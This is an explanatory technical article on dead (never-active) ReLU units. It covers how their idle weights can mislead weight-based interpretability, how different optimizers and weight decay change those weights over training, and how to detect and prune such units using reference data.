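# How never-active ReLU units distort the reading of a neural network's weights

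## Never-active units and why they matter when reading weights

A neural network computes its output in a sequence of layers, most of which multiply their input by a weight matrix, a table of numbers set during training. In larger language models, multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers, hold over two-thirds of the parameters, according to *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026). An MLP layer consists of many units, or neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and, in the classic design, outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

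In some trained networks, a portion of the units output zero on every input that anyone runs through the network. These never-active units, often called dead neurons, have no effect on the results, but their weights remain in the matrices. For someone who only uses the network, these weights just waste memory and computation. They are a problem for anyone trying to work out what the network does by examining its matrices, because nothing there marks which weights are idle.

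### The layer and its notation

An MLP layer takes a vector x and computes

h = max(0, W_in x + b)

y = W_out h

W_in has one row for each unit and one column for each entry of x. The vector b holds one bias per unit, and the maximum applies to each unit separately. Unit i therefore has input weights wᵢ (row i of W_in), a bias bᵢ, and output weights uᵢ (column i of W_out). Its output is the number hᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

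Written unit by unit, the second line becomes

y = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … + hₘuₘ

for a layer of m units. The input weights and the bias determine when a unit fires and how strongly, and the output weights determine what the unit adds to the result when it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives this as the standard form of the layer in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with four units for every entry of x. It also has a second bias, added to y at the end. That term is the same for every input and belongs to no unit, so it plays no part here.

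### Interpreting a network from its weights

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) divides the work into activation-based methods, which run inputs through a network and study how its parts respond, and weight-based methods, which examine the weight matrices directly. Activation-based methods often need a lot of data. To study an image model, for example, researchers record its responses to a dataset the size of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Their conclusions cover only the inputs in that dataset, so if a unit responds to something the dataset lacks, they will miss it.

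Weights do not have this limitation, at least in principle, because they stay the same whatever the input is. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, compares the goal of reading weights to reading a computer program, and holds that weights give the direct effect of one unit on another "in every context in which they appear". Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, point out that work on activations can extract features from a layer but generally cannot explain how the layer's weights construct them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, suggest that explaining a model in terms of its actual parameters should also make it easier to edit the model precisely and to predict what it will do on kinds of data that researchers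 did not study it on.

Three weight-based analyses are open to distortion by never-active units:

- Singular value analysis breaks a matrix into directions, ranks them by how strongly the matrix stretches a vector along each, and looks in the resulting list of singular values for signs of learned structure.
- Virtual-weight analysis multiplies the output weights of one component by the input weights of a later one and treats the product as a direct connection between the two.
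- Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

All three methods start from the full set of weight matrices. Parameter decomposition also runs data through the network, so the problem shows up differently there.

### What counts as never active

A unit is never active if it outputs zero on every input in the reference data, the inputs on which someone has measured activity. Ideally these come from the same distribution as the training data. A unit that fires on at least one of them is live. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, calling a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays so. The entire training set of a large language model is hard to check, so the reference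 data are a sample.

Whether a ReLU unit counts as never active depends on the data. If its input weights w are not all zero, the input x = t·w gives a weighted sum of t|w|² + b, which is positive once t is large enough. Every such unit therefore fires on some conceivable input, and "never active" can only mean that none of the inputs in use activate it. Liu's blog post *Training dynamics of A Single ReLU Neuron* (January 2026) has about the smallest possible example, a single unit that takes one number x between −1 and 1 and computes w₂·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + b₂. With w₁ = 1 and b₁ below −1, w₁x + b₁ is negative over the whole range, so the output is always b₂, whatever the value of w₂.

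Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) note in *Neurons in Large Language Models* that when a unit in a real model stays silent on a sample, it may be that no realistic input can activate it, or the unit may respond to a pattern too rare to appear in the sample. The second kind of unit has a function, so its weights are worth reading.

A ReLU layer leaves many of its units at zero on any single input, and Bushnaq and colleagues start from the observation that networks do not appear to use all their parameters on every input. If a unit is zero on one sentence but fires on the next, its weights still matter to the network's behaviour. Never-active units are the extreme case, because their weights do not matter on any reference input.

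### A layer with three units

A layer small enough to work out by hand shows how complete the freedom of these weights is. It has two input numbers, two output numbers and three units:

| Unit | Input weights | Bias | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | −1 | (−1, 2) |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | 1 | (p, q) |

Unit 3 has unknown output weights p and q. The reference data consist of three inputs, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1).

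| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Weighted sum plus bias, unit 3 | h₃ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | (0, 3) |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 | (0, 6) |

Unit 3 is never active on these data, so its contribution to the output, h₃ times (p, q), is always zero, and p and q don't appear in the last column. The layer gives exactly the same three outputs whether p and q are 0 and 0 or 100 and −100. The same algebra holds for a ReLU layer of any size and for all its never-active units at once.

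The largest singular value of W_out, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, is about 2.3 when p and q are zero and about 141 when p = 100 and q = −100. An analyst who compared the two matrices would conclude that the second layer had one overwhelmingly strong output direction, even though the two layers compute the same function on the reference data.

The input weights of unit 3 are more constrained, but they can still take any values that keep the weighted sum plus bias at or below zero on all three inputs. Multiplying (−3, 1) and the bias by any positive number preserves this condition, so unit 3's row of W_in can be arbitrarily long. With the values in the table, it is already the longest of the three rows.

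An analyst cannot tell from the matrices alone that unit 3 is never active on the reference data. Suppose the data also included a fourth input, (0, 1). Units 1 and 2 output zero on it, but unit 3 has a sum of 2, so it fires and the layer outputs (2p, 2q). This output depends only on p and q, which had no effect on the first three inputs. Adding the fourth input makes unit 3 active without changing W_in, b or W_out, so a method that uses only the matrices and biases would give the same answer with or without that input, and would be wrong in one of the two cases.

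A bound on the length of the inputs partly solves this problem. If every input has length at most R, a unit's weighted sum is at most R times the length of its input weight vector. A unit whose bias is below minus that product is therefore always silent. Liu's unit with b₁ below −1 is an example. But the test requires knowing R, which depends on the inputs, and it works for only some silent units. Unit 3 has a positive bias, so it fails the test, but it is silent on the three reference inputs.

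The fourth input also gives a reason to object to the word "distortion". The weights of unit 3 correctly describe what the layer would do at (0, 1), and the purpose of reading weights was to cover every context. Someone who studies a network's behaviour on unusual inputs would lose part of the answer by discarding the weights of silent units. The objection is weaker for someone who wants to know what the network has learned. While a ReLU unit outputs zero on all the training data, the training loss does not change its weights, so unit 3's behaviour at (0, 1) was not selected for that input. It is left over from the random starting values and any training before the unit went silent.

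### The size of the problem

The arithmetic for singular values, virtual weights and parameter decompositions uses an example layer of realistic proportions, with 512 inputs, 2,048 units and 512 outputs. In this example, 1,024 of the units are never active, and the weights started as independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. W_in and W_out contain 1,048,576 weights each. Each unit has one row of W_in and one column of W_out, so the never-active units account for half of each matrix. At the start of training, the input weight vector of a typical unit has length 0.02 × √512, or about 0.45.

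The proportions follow common practice. Cetin and colleagues use the same standard deviation, and the simpler of their two designs has the same ratio of four units per input number, though their layers are four times as wide. The share of one half is an example chosen for easy arithmetic, not a measurement.

The measured share of never-active units can be higher. In 2023, Voita and colleagues examined OPT, an older family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of encyclopedia articles, computer code, legal texts and other material. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the units never fired. These silent units were all in the first half of the model's layers. The 350-million-parameter model had none, and it differs from the others in where it applies normalization, a rescaling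 of the values that pass between layers.

Results for newer models are more mixed. Cetin and colleagues trained ReLU models with a mild penalty on activity, and on average across layers, over 30% of the units became permanently inactive. They counted a unit as dead after it had been silent for one training step, about a million tokens, which is a much shorter window than the one used for OPT. Many other recent models have replaced ReLU with smooth functions such as SiLU, which give small non-zero outputs where ReLU gives zero. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and hypothesizes that SiLU is the reason.

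Networks with smooth activation functions can have a similar problem. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, looked for units with both a very small update signal and a very small output in two models trained with Muon, a recent training algorithm. Such units made up about 28% of the first layer of Laguna-XS.2 and about 1% of all the MLP units of Rnj-1, mostly in the early layers. Almost exactly the same units met the criterion whether the text was web pages, mathematics or code. Because the criterion allows small nonzero outputs, the argument from the three-unit layer applies only approximately, and a large enough change to such a unit's output weights would affect the network's results.

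Many current models also use gated layers, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input. In the ReLU version that Cetin and colleagues trained, only one of the two sums, the gate, passes through the ReLU. If the gate is zero on all the reference data, the product is also zero, whatever the other sum is. The unit's output weights and the input weights of the other sum can then take any value without changing the outputs on that data. In a never-active plain ReLU unit, only the output weights can.

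## What training does to a never-active unit's weights

During training, an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights, mainly according to the gradient of the training loss, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This gradient is zero for all of a never-active unit's weights, so what happens to them depends on what the optimizer does without a gradient. They may stay exactly the same, shrink slowly over the rest of the run, or collapse toward zero within a few hundred steps.

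### The two zero gradients

Take one training example, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output y. A unit adds h·u to y, where h = max(0, w·x + b). The chain rule then gives

gradient for u = h · g

gradient for w = (g·u) · 1[w·x + b > 0] · x

gradient for b = (g·u) · 1[w·x + b > 0]

The factor 1[w·x + b > 0] is the slope of the ReLU. It is 1 when the weighted sum plus bias is positive and 0 when it is negative. The slope is undefined at exactly zero, where PyTorch sets it to 0 (*Spec2Weights*, 2026). A silent unit has h = 0 and slope 0, so all three gradients are zero.

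On the input (1, 1), unit 3 of the three-unit layer has a sum of −1, so the gradients for its weights are zero, whatever g and its output weights (p, q) are. On the input (0, 1), its sum is 2, so the gradient for its output weights is 2g, and the gradient for its input weights is g·(p, q) times (0, 1). If (0, 1) never occurs in the training data, the optimizer never receives these gradients.

At the end of training, a live unit's gradients may average to zero over the dataset, but they still differ from batch to batch, so its weights keep jittering. A never-active unit's weights don't jitter this way because its gradients are zero on every example.

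The argument also applies to gated layers. If a unit computes max(0, a·x) · (c·x) and its gate a·x is never positive, the gradients for a, c and the output weights are all zero. The argument does not apply to smooth activation functions such as SiLU, whose slope at −5 is about −0.027, so a nearly inactive SiLU unit still receives a small gradient.

All of this assumes that the unit is silent on all the training data, not just the reference data. A unit that fires once in 10,000 training steps still gets occasional weight updates, and these are large with Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. At Adam's default settings, a single gradient after a long silence moves a weight by about 30 times the learning rate in total, where the learning rate is the number that sets the size of each step. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 0.009, nearly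 half the typical starting size of a weight in the 512-input example layer.

### Silent from the start, or silenced later

A unit that never fired during training still has its random starting weights, perhaps scaled down, while one that fired for a while and then stopped, or "died", has weights that the training data shaped.

Few units in a wide layer should be silent at the first step. If a unit starts with a zero bias and random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, its weighted sum has an even chance of being positive on any given input. If 40 inputs pointed in independent random directions, the chance that the unit was silent on all of them would be about one in a trillion. The chance is higher for real inputs because they have directions in common. It also rises with depth when layers are narrow. *Synaptic Stripping* (Whitaker and Whitley, 2023) cites earlier theoretical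 work in which the probability that such "born dead" units block a network approaches one as the network gets deeper and narrower.

Units that die seem to do so mostly early in training. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tracked a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, as it trained with Adam. The number of inactive units rose suddenly near the start, and only a small portion of them recovered later. In the ReLU language models that Cetin and colleagues trained, the number of dead units settled after about 1,000 steps.

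When a unit dies this early, its weights may still be close to their random starting values or may have changed completely. Adam typically changes each weight by up to about the learning rate at every step. After 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.0003, a weight whose gradient always had the same sign could have moved by 0.3, which is fifteen times its typical starting size of 0.02. If the sign changed at random, the movement would be closer to 0.01.

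Whitaker and Whitley plotted the weights of individual units after each of the first ten epochs, or passes through the training data. A healthy unit's weights ended up roughly centred on zero. A dead unit's weights were already strongly skewed towards negative values after the first epoch and did not change after that. Whitaker and Whitley found this skew typical of the dead units in their networks. If all the inputs to a layer are positive or zero, as they are after another ReLU layer, the skew can be explained simply, because mostly negative weights then give a negative sum.

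A never-active unit's weights can mislead an analyst. If the unit died late in training, its input weights may still line up with a recognizable pattern in the data, and its output weights may still point in a direction that later layers use, but these alignments are left over from when the unit was active. An analyst with a saved copy of the starting weights could compare the direction of the unit's input weights before and after training. If the unit was silent from the start, the direction should be exactly the same, provided the optimizer left those weights alone or multiplied them all by the same factor.

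An optimizer with momentum also keeps moving the weights briefly after a unit's last gradient, because each update includes a running average of past gradients. With Adam's default settings, this average shrinks by 10% a step, to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps. If the unit's gradients were steady before it died, the leftover movement adds up to about nine times the learning rate, or 0.0027 at a rate of 0.0003. This movement continues in the direction of the updates that silenced the unit, so it usually pushes the unit further from activating. The effect is small, but a dead unit's final weights are not exactly the weights it had when it last fired.

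### Training without weight decay

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each weight, so a weight whose gradient is always zero never changes. The same is true of momentum SGD and Adam without weight decay, once any leftover momentum has died out. For a unit that was silent from the start, Adam's two running averages are both zero, so the update is zero divided by a small positive constant. Such units keep their random initial weights to the end of training, which is the worst case for anyone reading the matrices.

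Weights on an input that is always zero behave like a never-active unit's weights, because the gradient for the weights w contains the factor x. They form a column of W_in, while the unit's weights form a row. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, are zero in every image. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) conclude in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* that first-layer weights on such inputs keep their initial values unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks them exponentially.

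Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) found an apparent example of frozen weights in a large network using *DeepTracker*, a tool for visualizing how image classifiers train. They applied it to ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, during training on ImageNet photographs. The first layer has 64 filters, units that apply the same input weights at every position in the image, and two of them showed no change over the whole run. (A figure caption mentions only one.) The experts using the tool concluded that the two filters had probably died because of a high initial learning rate, and noted that they had not used a warm-up, a period of lower rates at the start.

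They then set the weights of the two filters to zero, which did not affect overall performance. When they did the same to randomly chosen filters in that layer, the network mislabelled a few thousand more images. This is direct evidence that the two filters did nothing useful.

This case is weaker evidence that the filters' weights were frozen, because the account of it does not mention whether weight decay applied to them. If it did, 300,000 steps at settings common for such networks (learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9, decay 0.0001) should have shrunk a dead filter's weights by a factor of about 10¹³. The filters may have had no decay, or the measure of change may have missed the shrinkage. The example measure that Liu and colleagues give for this chart is the cosine similarity between successive saved copies of a filter, which depends only on direction. A filter whose weights all shrank by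 the same proportion would appear unchanged. Liu and colleagues do report that further checking found no change in the weights, but they do not describe the check.

### Training with weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step, regardless of the loss gradient. With an L2 penalty, also called coupled decay, training adds λw to the loss gradient for each weight w, where λ is the decay coefficient, and the optimizer processes the sum. With decoupled decay, the optimizer processes only the loss gradient and shrinks the weight separately. AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay.

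Under plain SGD the two methods are the same. If η is the learning rate, a weight with no loss gradient becomes (1 − ηλ)w after each step. AdamW has the same effect on a never-active unit, because the Adam part of its update is zero. After T steps at a constant rate the weight has shrunk by a factor of

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ exp(−ηλT)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and 100,000 steps, a decay coefficient of 0.1 gives an exponent of −3, which leaves about 5% of the weight. A coefficient of 0.01 gives an exponent of −0.3 and leaves about 74%. In the example layer, a never-active unit's input weight vector would typically shrink from a length of 0.45 to about 0.02 with the stronger decay and 0.34 with the weaker one.

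Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go, and in that case ηT is replaced by the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. A schedule that averages half the peak rate would leave 22% and 86% instead. The shrinkage also starts only when the unit dies:

| Step at which the unit dies | Weight left at step 100,000, decay 0.1 | Weight left at step 100,000, decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 74% |
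| 50,000 | 22% | 86% |
| 90,000 | 74% | 97% |

Each percentage is relative to the weight at the time of death. Decay therefore shrinks the weights of units that died early the most, provided that the decay is strong and the run is long. All the weights of a unit shrink by the same factor, so its input and output weight vectors keep their direction even when they have lost most of their length.

These figures are calculated, but a measurement on a different kind of weight supports the formula. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) examines OLMoE, a language model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens with AdamW, a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay coefficient of 0.1. The model's embedding matrix has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and a row never receives a gradient if its token never occurs in the training text. The analysis found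 251 near-zero rows, 250 of which had lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, while the rows of all the tokens that did occur had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60.

The total of ηλ over the training schedule was about 26 to 27, and the observed lengths correspond to an exponent of about −26.3, which is close agreement over eleven orders of magnitude. The remaining row was larger, at 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, perhaps because its token appeared somewhere in the middle of training. An embedding row is not a ReLU unit, but AdamW applies the same rule to any weight in a decayed matrix that has no gradient. If OLMoE had used plain ReLU units, the weights of a unit that was dead from the start of training would have shrunk just as much.

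Momentum makes L2 decay faster. In the usual form of momentum SGD, each update includes a fraction μ of the previous one, so the effect of each small decay gradient builds up over several steps. *Spec2Weights* gives the exact recurrence for the factor c by which a weight without a loss gradient has shrunk after t steps:

c(t) = (1 + μ − ηλ) · c(t−1) − μ · c(t−2)

For small ηλ, the weights shrink by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − μ) per step. With the common value μ = 0.9, this is ten times as fast as plain SGD. If ηλ is larger than (1 − √μ)², which is 0.0026 for μ = 0.9, the weights overshoot zero and change sign as they shrink. A learning rate of 0.1 with a decay of 0.0001 gives ηλ = 0.00001, far below that threshold.

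### Muon

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of the gradients, the momentum matrix M, and updates the weights using M's polar factor, which has the same singular vectors as M but has every nonzero singular value set to one. Because this operation mixes all the entries of M, it is not obvious that a never-active unit still receives a zero update.

It does. For a matrix with more rows than columns and full rank, such as the momentum for W_in in the example layer, the polar factor is

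polar(M) = M (MᵀM)^(−1/2)

Row i of the polar factor is row i of M multiplied by a matrix, so a row of zeros stays zero. In practice Muon approximates the polar factor with repeated matrix multiplications, which also keep a row of zeros at zero. For W_out, which has more columns than rows, the matrix multiplies M from the left, so a column of zeros stays zero. A never-active unit therefore gets no update from Muon apart from decay. In the version that Dewulf and colleagues write out, the decay is decoupled, so the weights are multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, as they are under AdamW.

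Dewulf and colleagues prove a related result for small gradients. If a row of M has length ε, the matching row of the polar factor has length at most ε divided by the smallest singular value of M. In a matrix with more rows than columns, a unit that receives a weak gradient therefore also receives a weak update and can remain stuck. They rescale the rows of the update to the same length, which eliminated dead units in their models. The models in their main experiments use a smooth activation function, so there is always some gradient to enlarge. Rescaling would not help a ReLU unit with a gradient of exactly zero, because their formula divides the row by its own size plus a small constant, which leaves a zero row at zero.

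### Adam with an L2 penalty

The combination of Adam and an L2 penalty shrinks never-active units much faster than the other methods. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. At each step it subtracts

η · m / (√v + ε)

from the weight, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) Dividing by √v makes the step size largely independent of the size of the gradients. This is useful for ordinary training, but it also applies to the decay gradient λw when that is the only gradient a weight has.

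For a unit that is silent from the start, the first gradient under Adam with an L2 penalty is λw, so m is λw and √v is λ|w|. Their ratio is the sign of w, so the weight moves towards zero by η, whatever λ is. For a weight of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0003, AdamW with a decay coefficient of 0.1 would subtract 0.0000006 in the first step, while Adam with an L2 penalty would subtract 0.0003, 500 times as much. At that pace the weight would reach zero in 67 steps. It takes somewhat longer because v still includes the larger gradients from earlier steps, but the weight should fall below 1% of its starting value within a few hundred steps.

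A unit that dies later takes longer to collapse. When it dies, v still reflects the loss gradients from when the unit was active, which are usually much larger than λw. Because the decay gradient is divided by √v, it has little effect until v has faded. With the default settings, √v halves about every 1,400 steps. If the old loss gradients were 100 times as large as λw, √v takes about 9,000 steps to become comparable to λw, after which the weight collapses quickly.

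Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) analysed this collapse mathematically in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* and concluded that Adam with an L2 penalty needs on the order of log log(1/δ) steps to shrink a weight to size δ, compared with log(1/δ) for SGD and momentum SGD. At each step, Adam shrinks the weight by a proportion of roughly ηλ/√v, which grows as the gradients get smaller and v falls. If √v halves every 1,400 steps, the shrinkage rate doubles in the same time, so the logarithm of the weight falls exponentially fast. Under SGD, getting from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ takes as long as getting from 1 to 10⁻⁵, but under this idealized version of Adam it takes only about another 1,400 steps.

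The published proof does not fully establish this result. It assumes that the weight always stays above η/√(1 − β₂), where β₂ controls how slowly v changes. This limit is about 0.03 with the values Yaguchi and colleagues used in their MNIST experiments (η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999), but a rate of convergence towards zero must hold for much smaller weights. For their example starting weight of 0.2, the assumption fails before the accelerating part of the argument begins. One inequality in the proof implies that the weight falls below 0.03 within about 3,700 steps, and the accelerating part starts only after more than 20,000.

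The theorem as stated also leaves out the time scale. It gives the weight's size after t steps as of order exp(−2ᵗ), which would put it below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ after ten steps. In the proof, the exponent takes tens of thousands of steps to double. The basic mechanism is sound, and the calculation with ηλ/√v shows where the double exponential comes from, but the log log formula is best read as describing an idealized process.

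The idealized process also does not bring the weight all the way to zero. When Yaguchi and colleagues simulated a weight under Adam with no gradient except decay, it fell from 0.2 and then oscillated at around 10⁻¹⁰. They did not see this oscillation with momentum SGD. Adam's momentum makes the weight overshoot once the steps become large compared with the weight. For reading a weight matrix, 10⁻¹⁰ is effectively zero.

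Yaguchi and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units on MNIST and counted the units whose weights had collapsed, meaning that the input weight vector had a length below 10⁻¹⁵. With Adam and an L2 penalty, 70% of the units collapsed. No units collapsed with momentum SGD and the same penalty, or with Adam and no penalty. Accuracy was between 98.35% and 98.45% in all three cases. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, pruning the collapsed weights removed 53% of the parameters with Adam and none with AdamW.

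The network trained with AdamW could have any number of never-active units and still score zero, because the method counts only weights that are almost exactly zero, and decoupled decay rarely gets them there. With the learning rate and decay coefficient from the MNIST experiment, 0.001 and 0.0005, it would take about 69 million steps to shrink a weight vector of length 1 to 10⁻¹⁵. The MNIST runs lasted fewer than 100,000 steps.

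Studies that count inactive units report more mixed results. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) covers image classifiers that combine ReLU with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's sums using the average and spread of a batch. After training, some filters did not activate for any input. This happened with both L2 penalties and decoupled decay, and with both SGD and adaptive optimizers such as Adam. It was most common with an L2 penalty and an adaptive optimizer, and it disappeared with neither form of decay. In synthetic experiments in a follow-up, *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), the L2 penalty acted more strongly than decoupled decay under adaptive methods, which agrees with the arithmetic for a weight of 0.02.

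Decay also helps to cause inactivity. Yaguchi and colleagues followed 23 filters that ended up at zero under Adam, and found that their weights and activity declined together. The weights were already shrinking quickly while the filters still fired on some inputs. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that stronger L2 penalties led to more dead units in a ResNet-18, with both Adam and momentum SGD. So a network trained with Adam and a strong L2 penalty may have many never-active units, but their weights will mostly be close to zero and will distort the matrices little. Weak decay, or none, probably produces fewer such units but leaves each with larger weights.

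Some evidence suggests that decay and gradient compete in the same way in language models. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested a model with about 30 million parameters and the smooth activation function GELU, trained on short stories with Adam and an L2 penalty. It counted a unit as nearly unused if the length of its output weights was less than a tenth of the layer's average. Scaling each unit's decay in proportion to the size of its gradient, so that units with weak gradients also had weak decay, reduced the number of nearly unused units by 95% and slightly improved the model's predictions. These units were not necessarily silent, but the result supports the idea that weights collapse when decay outweighs the gradient.

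For a unit that never fires from the first step, the cases compare as follows:

| Optimizer | Change in the unit's weights |
|---|---|
| SGD, Adam or Muon without decay | None |
| SGD with L2 penalty | Shrink by a factor 1 − ηλ per step |
| Momentum SGD with L2 penalty, μ = 0.9 | Shrink about ten times as fast as under SGD |
| AdamW, or Muon with decoupled decay | Shrink by a factor 1 − ηλ per step |
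| Adam with L2 penalty | Move towards zero by about η per step at first, then collapse |

### How a silent unit can fire again

The zero gradients keep a unit's weights from learning, but the unit can still fire again if something else changes its weighted sum plus bias. Decay can do this, and its effect depends on the bias.

Weight decay often applies only to matrices, which leaves a never-active unit's bias b unchanged. Once decay has multiplied the unit's input weights w by a factor c, its sum on an input x is c(w·x) + b, which approaches b as c falls from 1 towards 0. If b is positive, the unit must eventually fire on every input in a finite dataset.

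Unit 3 has a bias of 1, and its sums on the three reference inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) are 1 − 3c, 1 − 2c and 1 − 5c. It is silent on all three when c = 1, but it starts firing on (1, 1) when c drops below one half. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, this takes about 23,000 steps. If nothing else changed, it would fire on (1, 0) after about 37,000 steps and on (2, 1) after about 54,000. But the unit starts receiving gradients as soon as it fires, and the resulting updates may make it useful or silence it again. If they silence it and leave its bias at zero or below, decay cannot reactivate it.

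If b is zero or negative, a unit that is silent on an input x, meaning that w·x + b is not positive, stays silent when w is multiplied by any c between 0 and 1. If w·x is positive, multiplying it by c makes it smaller, so the sum goes down. If w·x is zero or negative, so is c(w·x), and adding b does not make it positive. The same holds for a layer without biases, which behaves like one with b = 0. Biases can become negative during training. In experiments with randomly chosen labels in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), they drifted so far down that all the hidden units stopped firing on almost all inputs.

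If the bias decays at the same rate as the weights, the sum w·x + b becomes c(w·x + b), which keeps its sign as long as c is positive. *Spec2Weights* uses this argument to show that dead units stay dead under such decay. The exception is momentum SGD with ηλ above the 0.0026 threshold, where c can become negative. When it does, every negative sum turns positive and the unit fires.

Adam with an L2 penalty can make a silent unit fire even if its bias is zero, because it does not shrink all the weights by the same proportion. Suppose a unit has input weights (0.02, −0.01), no bias, and a single training input, (1, 3). Its weighted sum is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so it does not fire. At a learning rate of 0.0003, both weights begin to move towards zero by 0.0003 per step. After 33 steps the second weight is close to zero but the first is still above 0.01, so the sum is positive and the unit fires.

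Dufort-Labbé and colleagues deliberately use the bias to help make units die, so that they can remove them and shrink the network. In networks with batch normalization, each unit multiplies its normalized sum by a learned scale and adds a learned offset before the ReLU. They penalize the scales but not the offsets, because a negative offset helps make the unit inactive. The scale plays the same role as c in c(w·x) + b.

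Changes in earlier layers can make an inactive unit fire, whatever its bias. A deeper layer's inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, which keep changing during training, so the inputs can move into the region where a unit fires even while the unit itself remains frozen. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues describe this as a shift in the boundary between the active and inactive regions, and their measurements suggest that it happens to few units. In the first layer, the inputs are the data themselves, so a plain ReLU unit remains inactive for the rest of training if its weights and bias are frozen and it is inactive on all the training data.

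Some training methods also wake dead units on purpose. Whitaker and Whitley set the most negative 10% of each dead unit's input weights to zero after every epoch until the unit fired. In a network with two layers of 1,024 units trained on CIFAR-10, the number of dead units fell from 1,010 to 3, and accuracy rose from 53.9% to 54.4%. With four layers, the number fell from 2,610 to 53, but accuracy dropped from 55.0% to 54.7%. Adding random noise to all the weights can work too. When Dufort-Labbé and colleagues did this in small networks, far fewer units ended up dead than with the noise of ordinary SGD, which does not change a silent unit's weights.

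A unit that becomes active after a long period of decay has small gradients, so it would learn slowly at first under SGD. The gradient for its input weights contains the factor g·u, so if decay has reduced the output weights to 5% of their former size, that gradient is also 5% of what it would have been. Its output h is also small, which shrinks the gradient for the output weights. Adam largely compensates by rescaling the gradients, so the unit can acquire new weights of ordinary size within a few hundred steps.

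## Finding never-active units and removing them

A ReLU layer's weights and biases do not show which of its units are inactive on real data, so the dependable way to find never-active units is to run data through the network and record which units ever activate. This takes only forward passes, and deleting the units that never activate leaves every output on that data unchanged. It is harder to tell whether those units would also stay inactive on other inputs.

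### The procedure

1. Run the reference data through the network. For each unit, keep the largest value of w·x + b so far, taken just before the ReLU (the unit's maximum pre-activation).
2. List the units whose maximum is zero or less.
3. For each unit on the list, delete its row of W_in, its entry in b and its column of W_out.
4. Run the reference data through the smaller network and check that its outputs match the original ones.

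The first step stores one number per unit, regardless of the amount of data. It also works for models too large to fit on one graphics processor. Voita and colleagues recorded the activity of all the OPT models they studied, which had up to 66 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor by loading one layer at a time.

In the three-unit layer, the units' largest pre-activations over the three reference inputs are 2, 2 and −1. Only unit 3 is never active on these inputs, and deleting it leaves W_in and W_out as 2×2 matrices. The largest singular value of W_out is then about 2.3, regardless of p and q. In the 512-input example layer, the procedure deletes half of each matrix: 1,024 rows of W_in and 1,024 columns of W_out.

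A yes-or-no record of firing would be enough to list the never-active units, but the maximum also shows how close each one came to firing. Dividing its absolute value by the length of w gives the distance from the nearest reference input to the point where the unit switches on. For unit 3 this is 1/√10, or about 0.32, which is the distance from the reference input (1, 1) to (0.7, 1.1). Multiplying the unit's weights and bias by the same positive constant changes the maximum but not this distance.

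Some studies count a unit as inactive if its output stays below a small positive threshold. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used 0.01 when they tracked dead units in a ResNet-18. A positive threshold is sensible for smooth activation functions, but deleting the units below it no longer preserves the network's function exactly. For example, a unit with output 0.01 and output weights (100, −100) contributes a vector of length 1.4, which deletion would remove. For a plain ReLU unit, the threshold should be zero.

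In a gated ReLU layer, the analyst records the weighted sum that each unit passes through the ReLU. If a unit's sum is never positive, the analyst deletes its row from both input matrices and its column from the output matrix.

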